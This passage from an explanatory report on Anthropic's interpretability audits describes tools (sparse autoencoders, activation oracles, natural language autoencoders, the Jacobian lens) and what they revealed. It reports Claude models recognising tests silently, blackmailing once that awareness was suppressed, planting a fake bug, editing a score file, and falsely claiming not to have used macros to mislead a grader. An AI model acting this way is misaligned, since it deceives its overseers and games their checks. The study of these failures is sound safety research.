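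The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder with about 3 million features to investigate a single odd transcript. In it, an early snapshot of the model searched the web for news about interpretability research, and the auditor supplied fake reports that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability team in a scandal. The snapshot's reply described good progress in the field and omitted the reports. A feature for prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) was active on the search results. Features for ignoring such injections, for "holding back one's true thoughts" and for fake explanations were active before and during the reply. Anthropic concluded that its training against prompt injections had probably caused the omission, and that the model represented the omission internally as a kind of concealment.

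A black-box method gave similar evidence. When the researchers had the model analyse the transcript as an outside commentator, 12 of 30 analyses raised the possibility that the reply was deceptive or uncooperative. But the features also let the researchers look for more cases. They checked a random sample of transcripts from training for the same combination of features and found the pattern again, including one example in which the model silently ignored a hidden instruction to write in capital letters.

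Another feature, which the researchers labelled "fraud/deception", was hard to interpret. It responded to scams and false identities, but it was also active when a user harmlessly asked the model to play a role. Anthropic could not tell whether the model was treating the role-play as deceptive or checking that it was not.

### Did any finding affect a release?

There is no public evidence that an interpretability finding delayed or blocked the release of any of these models. Anthropic's stated reasons for releasing them mostly concerned dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons, and the safeguards those capabilities required. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment only of models "notably more capable" than earlier ones. Sonnet 4.5 fell below that threshold, so the policy did not require the white-box study. Anthropic wrote that all the testing in the card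 had informed the deployment, but it did not say that the study had affected the decision.

The alignment work had somewhat more influence on the decision for Opus 4.5. The model's scores were roughly high enough that Anthropic's benchmarks could no longer rule out its ability to automate AI research. The company therefore relied partly on a survey of 18 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher. It added that it could, if necessary, argue that the risk from misalignment was acceptable, and cited the low rate of misbehaviour in its audit. That rate came from behavioural tests, and interpretability contributed indirectly, by helping to check whether the model had behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested.

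The Sonnet 4.5 study seems to have affected later training and testing, but it was not the only influence. The model's own remarks had already shown that awareness was growing, though they could not show that unspoken awareness affected behaviour. The suppression experiments gave some evidence that it did. In October, Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of blackmail, murder and financial-crime scenarios from the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison quoted, because it no longer trusted them to represent real behaviour. With Opus 4.5, the company stopped using such scenarios as its main evidence on this kind of risk.

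Anthropic publishes a system card when it releases a model, so if an audit had stopped a release, there might be no card reporting it. These three cases therefore can't show what Anthropic would do if its researchers found something seriously wrong just before a launch.

### Only Anthropic can run the test

Anthropic built, sold and audited Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research also tested the model before release. The Institute found that when asked directly, Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising tests compared with earlier models. This helped Anthropic interpret its own results. The model had probably been able to recognise tests since early in post-training, and later training had made that recognition more prominent. But the white-box experiments were Anthropic's own, and people who can only exchange text with Claude cannot repeat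 them.

The results depended on many small decisions by Anthropic's researchers, who named the features, selected 14 directions, set the strength by hand and left out transcripts that a classifier had marked as nonsense. Changing any of these choices might have changed the figure of 8–9%. Readers can judge whether the choices sound reasonable, but they can't test how others would have affected the results.

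Outsiders have contributed ideas. *Tim Hua's Shortform* discussed the suppression experiments in the week of the release, and for Opus 4.5 Anthropic built some of its directions from prompts in a paper by Hua and colleagues. These contributions improve the method, but they don't let anyone check the result independently.

To Anthropic's credit, it published the Sonnet 4.5 finding even though the study gave readers a reason to discount the safety scores it was announcing, which were its best so far. But publishing this finding is only weak evidence that the company would disclose more damaging ones.

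In the hidden-objectives exercise, the organisers knew what was wrong with the model and the investigators did not. The release audits lacked both safeguards. Anthropic could restore them by letting an outside body train a secret flaw into a copy of Claude, then seeing whether its own team finds it. The outside body would not need to take the model's weights out of the company. Finding the flaw would not prove that any particular release was safe, but it would give people outside Anthropic some evidence of what the team can detect with its tools.

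## What have tools that describe a model's internal state in words added since late 2025?

A sparse autoencoder gives researchers a list of active features, but they still have to work out what each one means. Since December 2025, Anthropic and its collaborators have published three tools whose output is in words. An activation oracle answers questions about an activation, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes it in a few short paragraphs, and the Jacobian lens lists the words the activation makes the model more likely to say. With these tools, Anthropic has found signs that Claude often recognises tests without saying so, and has traced some odd behaviour to a likely cause. But the descriptions are sometimes false, so they are more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

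### Activation oracles

The idea of training a language model to answer questions about activations predates 2025. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a wider range of tasks than earlier work had, and tested them on harder ones. Four of them were affiliated with Anthropic, including Samuel Marks, first author of the paper on the 2025 exercise with a planted flaw.

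The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. A researcher runs the original model on some text and records its activations at one layer. The researcher then gives the oracle a prompt that contains a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, software adds the recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h:

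h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The bars stand for the length of a vector. The formula keeps the direction of v but makes it as long as h, so activations from different sources have comparable strength. If h is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and v is (0, 20), then v is rescaled to (0, 5) and the result is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). The oracle then answers the question in ordinary text.

The oracle must be trained on questions with known answers, and Karvonen and colleagues used about a million. In some, the model had been given an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, and the oracle had to describe the assistant's manner. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the recorded ones. Nobody has to label these prediction examples, so any text can supply more.

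The tests were harder because the answers did not appear in the text. In one, the researchers applied the oracle to models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box method. When the secret was an encoded instruction in the prompt, it scored 59%, against 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best white-box method on all four auditing tasks, and the best method of any kind on three. Training took only 10 GPU hours for a model with 8 billion parameters.

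A high score can still mislead, because an activation carries a lot of information about the surrounding text and an oracle may reconstruct that text and answer from it. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), this makes oracles hard to evaluate. Karvonen and colleagues tried to rule out such reconstruction by training models on invented biographies of 100 fictional people, then recording activations from prompts that contained only a person's name. Asked for details such as the person's favourite food, the oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% before any oracle training. The oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35% of the time. The oracles therefore recovered some information that the models had learned and the prompts did not contain, but not reliably.

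Oracles also often guess when they have little evidence, because they were not trained to express doubt, and the question itself can suggest an answer. If an auditor asks whether a model has inferred that its user is Russian, an oracle may answer yes because that sounds plausible.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) explains a model's activations in words without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues presented the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Kit Fraser-Taliente had invented it while in the Anthropic Fellows Program. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023, and Chalnev arrived at a closely related one at about the same time as Anthropic.

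An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer writes an explanation of a single activation. The activation reconstructor tries to reproduce the original activation from that explanation alone. If the explanation leaves out something important, the reconstruction should be poor.

Call the activation h and the reconstruction ĥ. Training tries to make the squared error between them as small as possible, on average:

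loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns in the ordinary way, because the researchers can show it the correct activation for each explanation. They can't do the same for the verbalizer, since nobody knows what the correct explanation is. They train it with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn high rewards. The reward for an explanation is the reconstruction error with a minus sign:

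reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training compares them. Suppose three explanations lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. Their rewards are −0.2, −0.3 and −0.7, which average −0.4. Training makes the two explanations above the average more likely and the third less likely. A further penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing from drifting too far from its original style.

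Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A reconstructor that always produced the mean activation would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. For example, if guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the NLA's FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

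### How a false explanation can give a good reconstruction

The reward does not depend on whether an explanation is true, or even readable. The verbalizer and the reconstructor could in principle develop a private code in which an odd string of words stands for a particular activation. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on ordinary prose. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 excerpts of text and asked it to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the descriptions. This training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. However, the verbalizer starts by imitating another model's guesses, which the researchers acknowledge introduces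 unknown biases.

They then checked whether the finished NLAs' explanations used a private code. They paraphrased the text, shuffled its points and translated it into French, and the FVE fell only slightly each time. Most of the information therefore seems to be in the plain meaning of the words.

An explanation in plain words can still be false. Given a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. The error may still have helped the reconstructor, because the title points to the right dynasty and kind of document. When the researchers deleted individual claims from explanations, reconstruction suffered most from the loss of true claims, but it also suffered more from the loss of false claims related to the text than from the loss of unrelated false ones. Training for reconstruction therefore favours true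 claims only weakly, and it can also favour a false claim on the right theme.

Changes during training support this. As the FVE rose, the explanations became more informative on five tests where the researchers knew roughly what an activation should contain, though the Opus 4.6 NLA improved only from 83% to 86% on one of them. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly the same.

Invented claims about a model's reasoning are harder to catch than invented quotations, because there is no text to check them against. The verbalizer is a whole language model and can make inferences of its own. If an activation represents a threatened shutdown and a compromising secret, the verbalizer might infer that the scene is a test even if the original model had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider unsupported inference the most worrying possibility. They speculate that it is limited because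 the verbalizer receives only one activation, not the whole conversation.

In practice, the researchers trust general themes more than details and give more weight to a claim that recurs in the explanations of several nearby tokens. They derived both rules from claims about the text, where they could count the errors. It is unknown whether the rules work equally well for claims about a model's reasoning.

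Researchers can test an explanation more directly by editing it. Anthropic had found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when completing a couplet, chooses a rhyme before it begins the line. In an NLA explanation of the same couplet for Opus 4.6, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. The line then often ended in "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time.

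That experiment might only have made mouse-related words more likely. In another, Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions contained a hint that it would be rewarded for even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model to match, it gave odd numbers much more often. The edit contained no request for odd numbers, so the explanation had probably captured something that influenced the choice. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model, so outsiders can't easily check it.

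### Causes of odd behaviour in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of two models from the first half of 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, a user in distress mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The NLA explanations mentioned Russian before the model reached the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne", which suggests that "vodka" had not caused the switch.

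The explanations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated some of the training prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They looked for such data and found it. This is probably the most useful result from the Opus 4.6 audit, because the explanations led the researchers to a fault in the training data that they could confirm without the NLA.

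In another case, an automated behavioural test gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the explanations, it had worked out 491 before it used the tool. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not been planning to deceive. They checked part of this with an attribution graph, a diagram of features that Anthropic introduced in 2025. It showed that the model had calculated its own answer early and relied on it more than on the tool's.

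In a more troubling case, Mythos Preview had to complete a task during training without using macros (small programs that automate repeated steps). It used one anyway and added a line to its code claiming that it had not. The explanations contained explicit reasoning about how to mislead the grader, but none of this reasoning appeared in what the model wrote.

In all three cases, a careful reader of the output could have seen that something was wrong. The NLA added a possible reason, which matters most for the macro. A false line in a program might be a careless mistake, but it is much more serious if the model added it to deceive. The evidence of intent comes mainly from the NLA's explanations, which are least trustworthy on this kind of question.

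Anthropic has used the new tools alongside the older ones. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside digest of the Mythos Preview system card, lists a sparse autoencoder among the methods Anthropic used on that model. The autoencoder's features included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

### Tests that Claude recognised without saying so

Black-box methods are weakest at detecting when a model is aware of being tested but does not mention it. One of Anthropic's standard safety tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is going to replace it and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. But an NLA explanation contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".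 An auditor who saw only the transcript would have concluded that the model behaved well in a situation it believed to be real.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how common this was on 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. From each transcript they took 50 random tokens of the model's response, generated an explanation for each, and had another model judge whether the explanation referred to a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one of its 50 explanations did. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing, and it did so in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail evaluation.

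Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives some of the individual figures. The rate was 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, 26% on the popular coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

The threshold of 5% comes from a control. Two of 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, counted as aware, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. Because a single explanation decides the verdict on a whole transcript, small errors add up quickly. If the judge wrongly flagged one explanation in every thousand, about 5% of transcripts would seem aware:

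1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them, which does not by itself rule out errors at that rate. The figure of less than 1% for ordinary conversations is more reassuring. But the judge may make more mistakes on tests, because it had particular trouble telling explanations that refer to a test from ones that only describe the format of an exam question.

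On the blackmail evaluation, the measure seems to have missed some of the model's awareness of being tested, since it found less than the model expressed in writing. A sample of fifty tokens from a response of several thousand will often miss the short passage where the model mentions a test. More worryingly, even the explanations for tokens right next to that passage did not reflect it. An NLA's explanations can therefore omit a suspicion that the model has just written down, so a low score is poor evidence that a model believes a scenario is real.

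Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. They steered Opus 4.6 towards and away from the idea of being tested, and measured awareness rose and fell accordingly on all six evaluations. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

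This is fairly good evidence that NLAs detect some unspoken awareness. The figures are useful for comparing tests, but they are not probabilities, so a score of 26% does not mean that Claude is 26% sure it is in a test.

The score also does not show that awareness of being tested changed what the model did. Some explanations mentioned SWE-bench by name, but this recognition may well not have affected the model's answers, just as a programmer who recognises an exam question does not necessarily answer it differently. Awareness could matter a great deal on an alignment test. To find out whether it does, researchers have to suppress it, as Anthropic did in its 2025 audits.

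### A second look for the hidden objective

For a test with a known answer, Anthropic reused the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that it had trained to exploit the biases of reward models. This time the auditor was an AI agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that could talk to the model and use various sets of tools. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model had learned about documented biases in reward models and was exploiting them. Listing the model's quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, was not enough.

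Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won between 12% and 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. The effect of each tool depended on what else the agent could search:

| Data the agent could search | Effect of an NLA | Effect of a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wins rose from under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable gain |
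| All the training data | Wins rose | No reliable gain |
| Only the pretraining data | No gain | No reliable gain |

The agents did well when they had only the pretraining data because it contained the invented documents about reward models, and a simple search soon found them. When the agents also had the data from later training, they mostly searched that data, which was the wrong place to look.

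The poor result for sparse autoencoders changes how to interpret the 2025 exercise, in which three teams of people succeeded using both autoencoders and the training data. For the new test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both the autoencoder and the NLA on generic text that did not include the invented documents. The autoencoder still had features for individual quirks, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none that clearly stood for the biases of reward models. The NLA did better partly because it started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the documents. Auditors could start an NLA this way for any model whose weights they have.

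A success rate of 12% to 15% is low, but agents can try many times. If attempts are independent, ten attempts at 13% should produce at least one success about 75% of the time, though the auditors would still have to work out which of the ten reports was right. The NLA mainly helped agents connect a quirk they had already noticed to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of quirks they found.

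The choice of layer raises a bigger doubt. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When NLAs were trained on a layer two thirds of the way through, the depth Anthropic used for its other quantitative tests, their explanations mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Auditors who did not already know the secret would not have had the earlier work to guide their choice of layer.

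They could train an NLA for several layers, but that would take a lot of compute. For Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU hours. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript therefore produces about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard much longer transcripts as impractical, although these are common in real audits. Researchers therefore have to choose which passages to explain, and they cannot use an NLA to monitor every token while a model trains.

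### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers described the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It turns an activation into a ranked list of single tokens, usually words or parts of words. It doesn't need a second language model to write an explanation, so it takes less compute than tools that do.

Suppose researchers make a small change to an activation in one of a model's middle layers. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final layer, both at that position in the text and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of numbers that gives the size of each of these effects. The researchers calculate it for 1,000 prompts and average the results, which gives one table, J, for each layer. They then apply it to any activation h from that layer:

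word scores = W × J × h

Here W is the table the model already uses to turn its final activations into scores for possible next words. The full method also rescales J × h. The highest-scoring words are the ones this activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

Averaging over prompts makes the result general. In an invented example, a change raises the score for "spider" by 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 in three prompts, and changes the score for "eight" by 0.9, −0.5 and −0.4. The averages are 1 for "spider" and 0 for "eight", so the change stands for "spider". Its effect on "eight" in the first prompt was specific to that prompt, which perhaps asked how many legs a spider has.

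Usually no more than about 25 words are strongly active at once. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that can be built from so few words. The J-space component accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations, but it has a large influence on what the model can report. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was high on the list just before the answer. When they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model said "Rugby".

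They repeated such exchanges across 14 categories, after splitting the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. Exchanging it brought the new word into the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for exchanging the part outside.

The lens can also reveal work that doesn't appear in the model's output. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 worked out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens's list of words changed from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones.

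The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes at once, and that only this part is conscious. Anthropic invited comments from two of the theory's developers, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, and published them in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Anthropic's researchers took no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which explains the findings and reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that they do not settle the question.

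The limits of the J-space matter more for auditors. According to Anthropic, it is not involved in most of what a model does, such as using correct grammar or recalling simple facts. The researchers warn that a misaligned behaviour might become so practised that it bypasses the J-space, in which case the lens would miss it. The lens also has no single entry for a concept such as "prompt injection", which appears as two separate words. Its lists do not show how the words relate to one another, and some lists make no sense.

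### What the lens showed in audits

The researchers applied the lens to Sonnet 4.5 while it read the emails in a blackmail scenario, before it had written anything. The lens's word list included "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the news of the shutdown. "Fake" and "fictional" also appeared early on, so the model seems to have registered both an opportunity for blackmail and that the scene was artificial.

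They then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments connected with artificiality, including "fake", "scenario" and "testing". The share of responses in which Sonnet 4.5 said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 responses (7%), up from none of 180 before the removal. In most of the other responses, it still refused on ethical grounds. The increase in blackmail agrees with Anthropic's 2025 finding that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests.

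The main comparison was with the unaltered model, not with one that had 28 unrelated words removed, so some of the change may be due to general damage to the altered model's reasoning. Removing "fake" also complicates the result, because the model may use that word to recognise dishonesty as well as tests.

In one transcript from the Opus 4.6 audit, the model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the list when the model changed course, and "fake" appeared at the word "add", before its text contained any hint of deception. In another transcript, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead, and the list included "manipulation" and "realistic". In these cases "fake" and "manipulation" seem to describe what the model was doing, whereas in the blackmail scenario "fake"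 seems to describe its surroundings, and a reader can tell which is meant only from the context.

The lens also gave slightly different evidence on what seems to be the same rigged-tool test that Anthropic examined with an NLA. The lens showed "hiding" before the tool returned the wrong result and "secret" immediately after, whereas the NLA explanations did not mention deception until the model gave its answer. But the instructions had told the model that users could not see the tool's output, so both words could simply reflect that. Neither the lens nor the NLA establishes whether the model meant to conceal anything.

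Models with planted flaws allow a clearer test. The researchers applied the lens to the Haiku model with the hidden objective, just as it began to respond to ordinary requests such as "What is 17 times 23?" The words "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the top 25, but never in a version of the model without the flaw. The logit lens, an older and simpler method that applies W to the activation without J, found neither word in the flawed model.

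A second model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. At the start of its answers to ordinary coding requests, its lists contained words such as "secretly", "trick" and "fraud", which hardly ever appeared for a normal model. These words already appeared after the model had read documents about cheating, before it had practised cheating. The lens did not reveal the problem on requests that did not involve code.

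These results make the lens a promising way to screen models with little effort, but the researchers already knew both secrets and counted words that matched them. An auditor who didn't know the secrets would have seen "reward" and "bias" in a list with "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and might have overlooked them.

The researchers also found a way to change what the J-space contains. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with reflections on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. In later tests, without being asked to reflect, it had to summarise work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and fabricated one. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.07, compared with 0.25 before the training. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more active in its J-space. When the researchers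 removed 176 such words, the score rose to 0.22, although removing them from the original model had made no difference.

That is strong evidence that the words in the J-space affect behaviour. It also creates a problem for audits. Amodei warned in 2025 that a scan becomes less reliable once developers train on its results. Reflection training fills the J-space with words about honesty, though it does not use the lens as a target. If Anthropic used this training on a model it planned to release, auditors who found "honest" and "ethical" in the J-space would have less reason to be reassured.

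## Was understanding the whole network a realistic goal?

Anthropic's most ambitious hope was to understand everything that goes on inside a powerful model. The methods the team used from 2023 to 2025 could probably not have achieved this, and Olah described most of the reasons in 2024. Critics elsewhere argued that the results would never be reliable enough, or that the whole approach was mistaken. In October 2026, a former colleague of Olah's argued that the main obstacle had never existed.

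### The team's own list of obstacles

In July 2024, two months after the team published its map of Claude 3 Sonnet, Olah wrote in one of Anthropic's informal updates that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the field's most important problem. Work on sparse autoencoders had since progressed enough for him to look further ahead, and he described five more problems. They included undiscovered features, computation spread across layers, attention, and getting from understanding the parts to understanding the whole.

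Olah suggested that the missing features might be a kind of "dark matter". By his count the team had found 13 million features, including some for San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude's knowledge also covered small coffee shops and street intersections in the city, and Olah assumed that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places. If the same ratio held for the rest of Claude's knowledge, the model would have more than a billion features.

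Rare features are hard to find because an autoencoder needs examples to learn from. In the 8 billion samples that the team used for its one-layer model, a feature that appeared once in a hundred million tokens would be active about 80 times, and one a hundred times rarer might never be active. Olah thought that features below some frequency might stay invisible unless the method became orders of magnitude more efficient. He added that rare features matter less because a model seldom uses them, although his guiding goal, a guarantee against deliberate harm, would require researchers to find them too.

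There may be no definite list of features to complete. After mapping Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's researchers wrote that they could not estimate the number of features or say how they would know they had them all, "if that's even the right frame", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024). Some concepts may form a continuous range. If a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, researchers could keep adding directions to their list indefinitely. Olah expected most of the field's methods to work for continuous concepts too, provided that features still add together and scale as the methods assume. If they don't, he wrote, researchers would have to start again.

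The team made the most progress on computation spread across layers. A model can build up a feature over several layers, so a dictionary for one layer may capture only one stage of that process. The team's 2025 cross-layer transcoder addressed this problem, though imperfectly.

Attention was harder to understand. One attention head may take part in several unrelated operations, and several heads may share a single operation, so studying heads one at a time can mislead researchers, just as studying mixed neurons did. Anthropic made this "attention superposition" a priority in 2024. In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported in *Progress on Attention* that they had tried several ideas and that the work was still developing.

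Researchers face a further problem when they try to move from explaining one answer to explaining a whole model. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) examines connections that exist only because features overlap. For example, suppose a network stores "Texas" in the direction (1, 0) and "violin" in the direction (0.3, 0.95). A later neuron that promotes the word "Austin" takes only the first number as input, with a weight of 1. Multiplying out the weights gives a connection of 1 from Texas to Austin and 0.3 from violin to Austin. The violin connection is a side effect of the overlap and does not reflect anything the model has learned.

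On a single prompt few features are active, so few of these false connections get in the way. A map of the whole model would have to deal with all of them, and the 30 million features of Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder make about 450 trillion pairs. Olah and colleagues wrote that avoiding this problem was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. The team's most impressive result of 2025 therefore depended on bypassing one of the obstacles to a full account.

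In 2024 Olah was still optimistic, because few people had worked on the five obstacles he listed and researchers could work on several at once, whereas superposition had held up almost everything else. But he acknowledged that even after overcoming all five, researchers would still have to understand the network itself.

### Google DeepMind's comparison with simple probes

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task. They reasoned that if the technique would eventually help with ambitious goals, it should already let people do something they could not easily do without it.

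The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. The researchers combined harmful requests from one dataset with harmless ones from another. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks and included some prompts that looked harmful but were innocent, such as ones that asked only how many words the text contained. They trained their detectors on 4,046 examples. The hardest test used another 3,850 from other datasets, disguised with jailbreaks that did not appear in training.

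One detector was a linear probe on a single layer's activations. The others used between one and 50 features from an autoencoder. Smith and colleagues expected the probe to do at least as well as the others on familiar data. They thought the autoencoder detectors might do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

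The linear probe also did best on the unfamiliar prompts, with an AUROC of 0.999. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so the probe ranked about one pair in a thousand wrongly. Detectors that used a single feature did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Detectors that used about 20 features could fit it, but they lost more accuracy than the probe on the new jailbreaks, although the researchers had predicted they would lose less.

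The researchers also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, to find out whether the autoencoder was losing information. On the unfamiliar prompts, this lowered the AUROC by 0.048, or by 0.039 if they had first trained the autoencoder further on conversations. A fall from 0.999 to about 0.95 means that the probe misranks about one in 20 pairs of positive and negative examples, instead of one in a thousand.

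The autoencoder did help the researchers clean their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Correcting such differences between the two sets probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoder. Smith and colleagues thought they could plausibly have found the differences without the autoencoder.

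Bricken and others at Anthropic had found that autoencoders had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology when they used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Smith and colleagues tried the same procedure and gained little. They also knew of several groups with negative results on related tasks. Smith and colleagues did not think any single failure was decisive, but they reasoned that if autoencoders were a great advance, tasks where they beat simpler methods should have been easier to find. They concluded that the field had probably invested too much in autoencoders.

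Smith and colleagues' test is good evidence against using an autoencoder to detect a known problem when thousands of labelled examples are available. It is much weaker evidence against using one to find problems that nobody has thought of, and they still recommended autoencoders for exploring unexplained failures. They tested only lists of features, so their results are not direct evidence about circuits.

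### Can a search for deception ever come up reliably empty?

Neel Nanda, who had taken part in that research, wrote in reply to Amodei's essay that he no longer believed interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems. He doubted that any current line of research offered one. As a rough standard for "highly reliable", he suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

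Nanda's argument depends heavily on the difficulty of proving a negative. An auditor who finds a circuit for deceiving people has learned something important, but an auditor who finds nothing may have missed it. Nobody knows whether understanding 90% of the model, or even 99.99%, would be enough to rule deception out. Nanda thought that models contain some clean structure and a huge mess of half-learned rules and special cases. He guessed that deception would be in the clean part, but he wasn't sure. A clever model might also learn to hide its computation from researchers' tools.

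Researchers also have no known correct explanation of a network against which to measure their progress. Anthropic's team had run into this problem with one of its oldest results, the 2021 tables of three-token patterns. When some members tried to reproduce the tables, they found the results unexpectedly sensitive to small details of how they trained the model. According to Anthropic, between 25% and 75% of the entries made sense in the best runs. The researchers advised suspicion if fewer than about 10% did, because the reader might be interpreting "mirages".

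Much of this criticism does not undermine Amodei's goal for 2027, which requires detecting most problems, a far lower standard than 99.9%. Nanda considered behavioural tests just as flawed as interpretability and wanted to use both. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and interpretability misses half. If the two fail independently, together they miss only 10%. But if interpretability misses every model that the behavioural tests miss, adding it catches no more dangerous models. Its value therefore depends less on its overall accuracy than on whether it works where the other tests fail. Anthropic has always argued that it would do so for deceptive models.

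Nanda made an exception for a future in which large numbers of AI systems do the research, because he did not feel able to predict what they might achieve. Olah had also reluctantly come to accept automation, so reaching the original goal may require help from the same kind of systems that researchers meant to check.

### Is a large model too complicated to explain?

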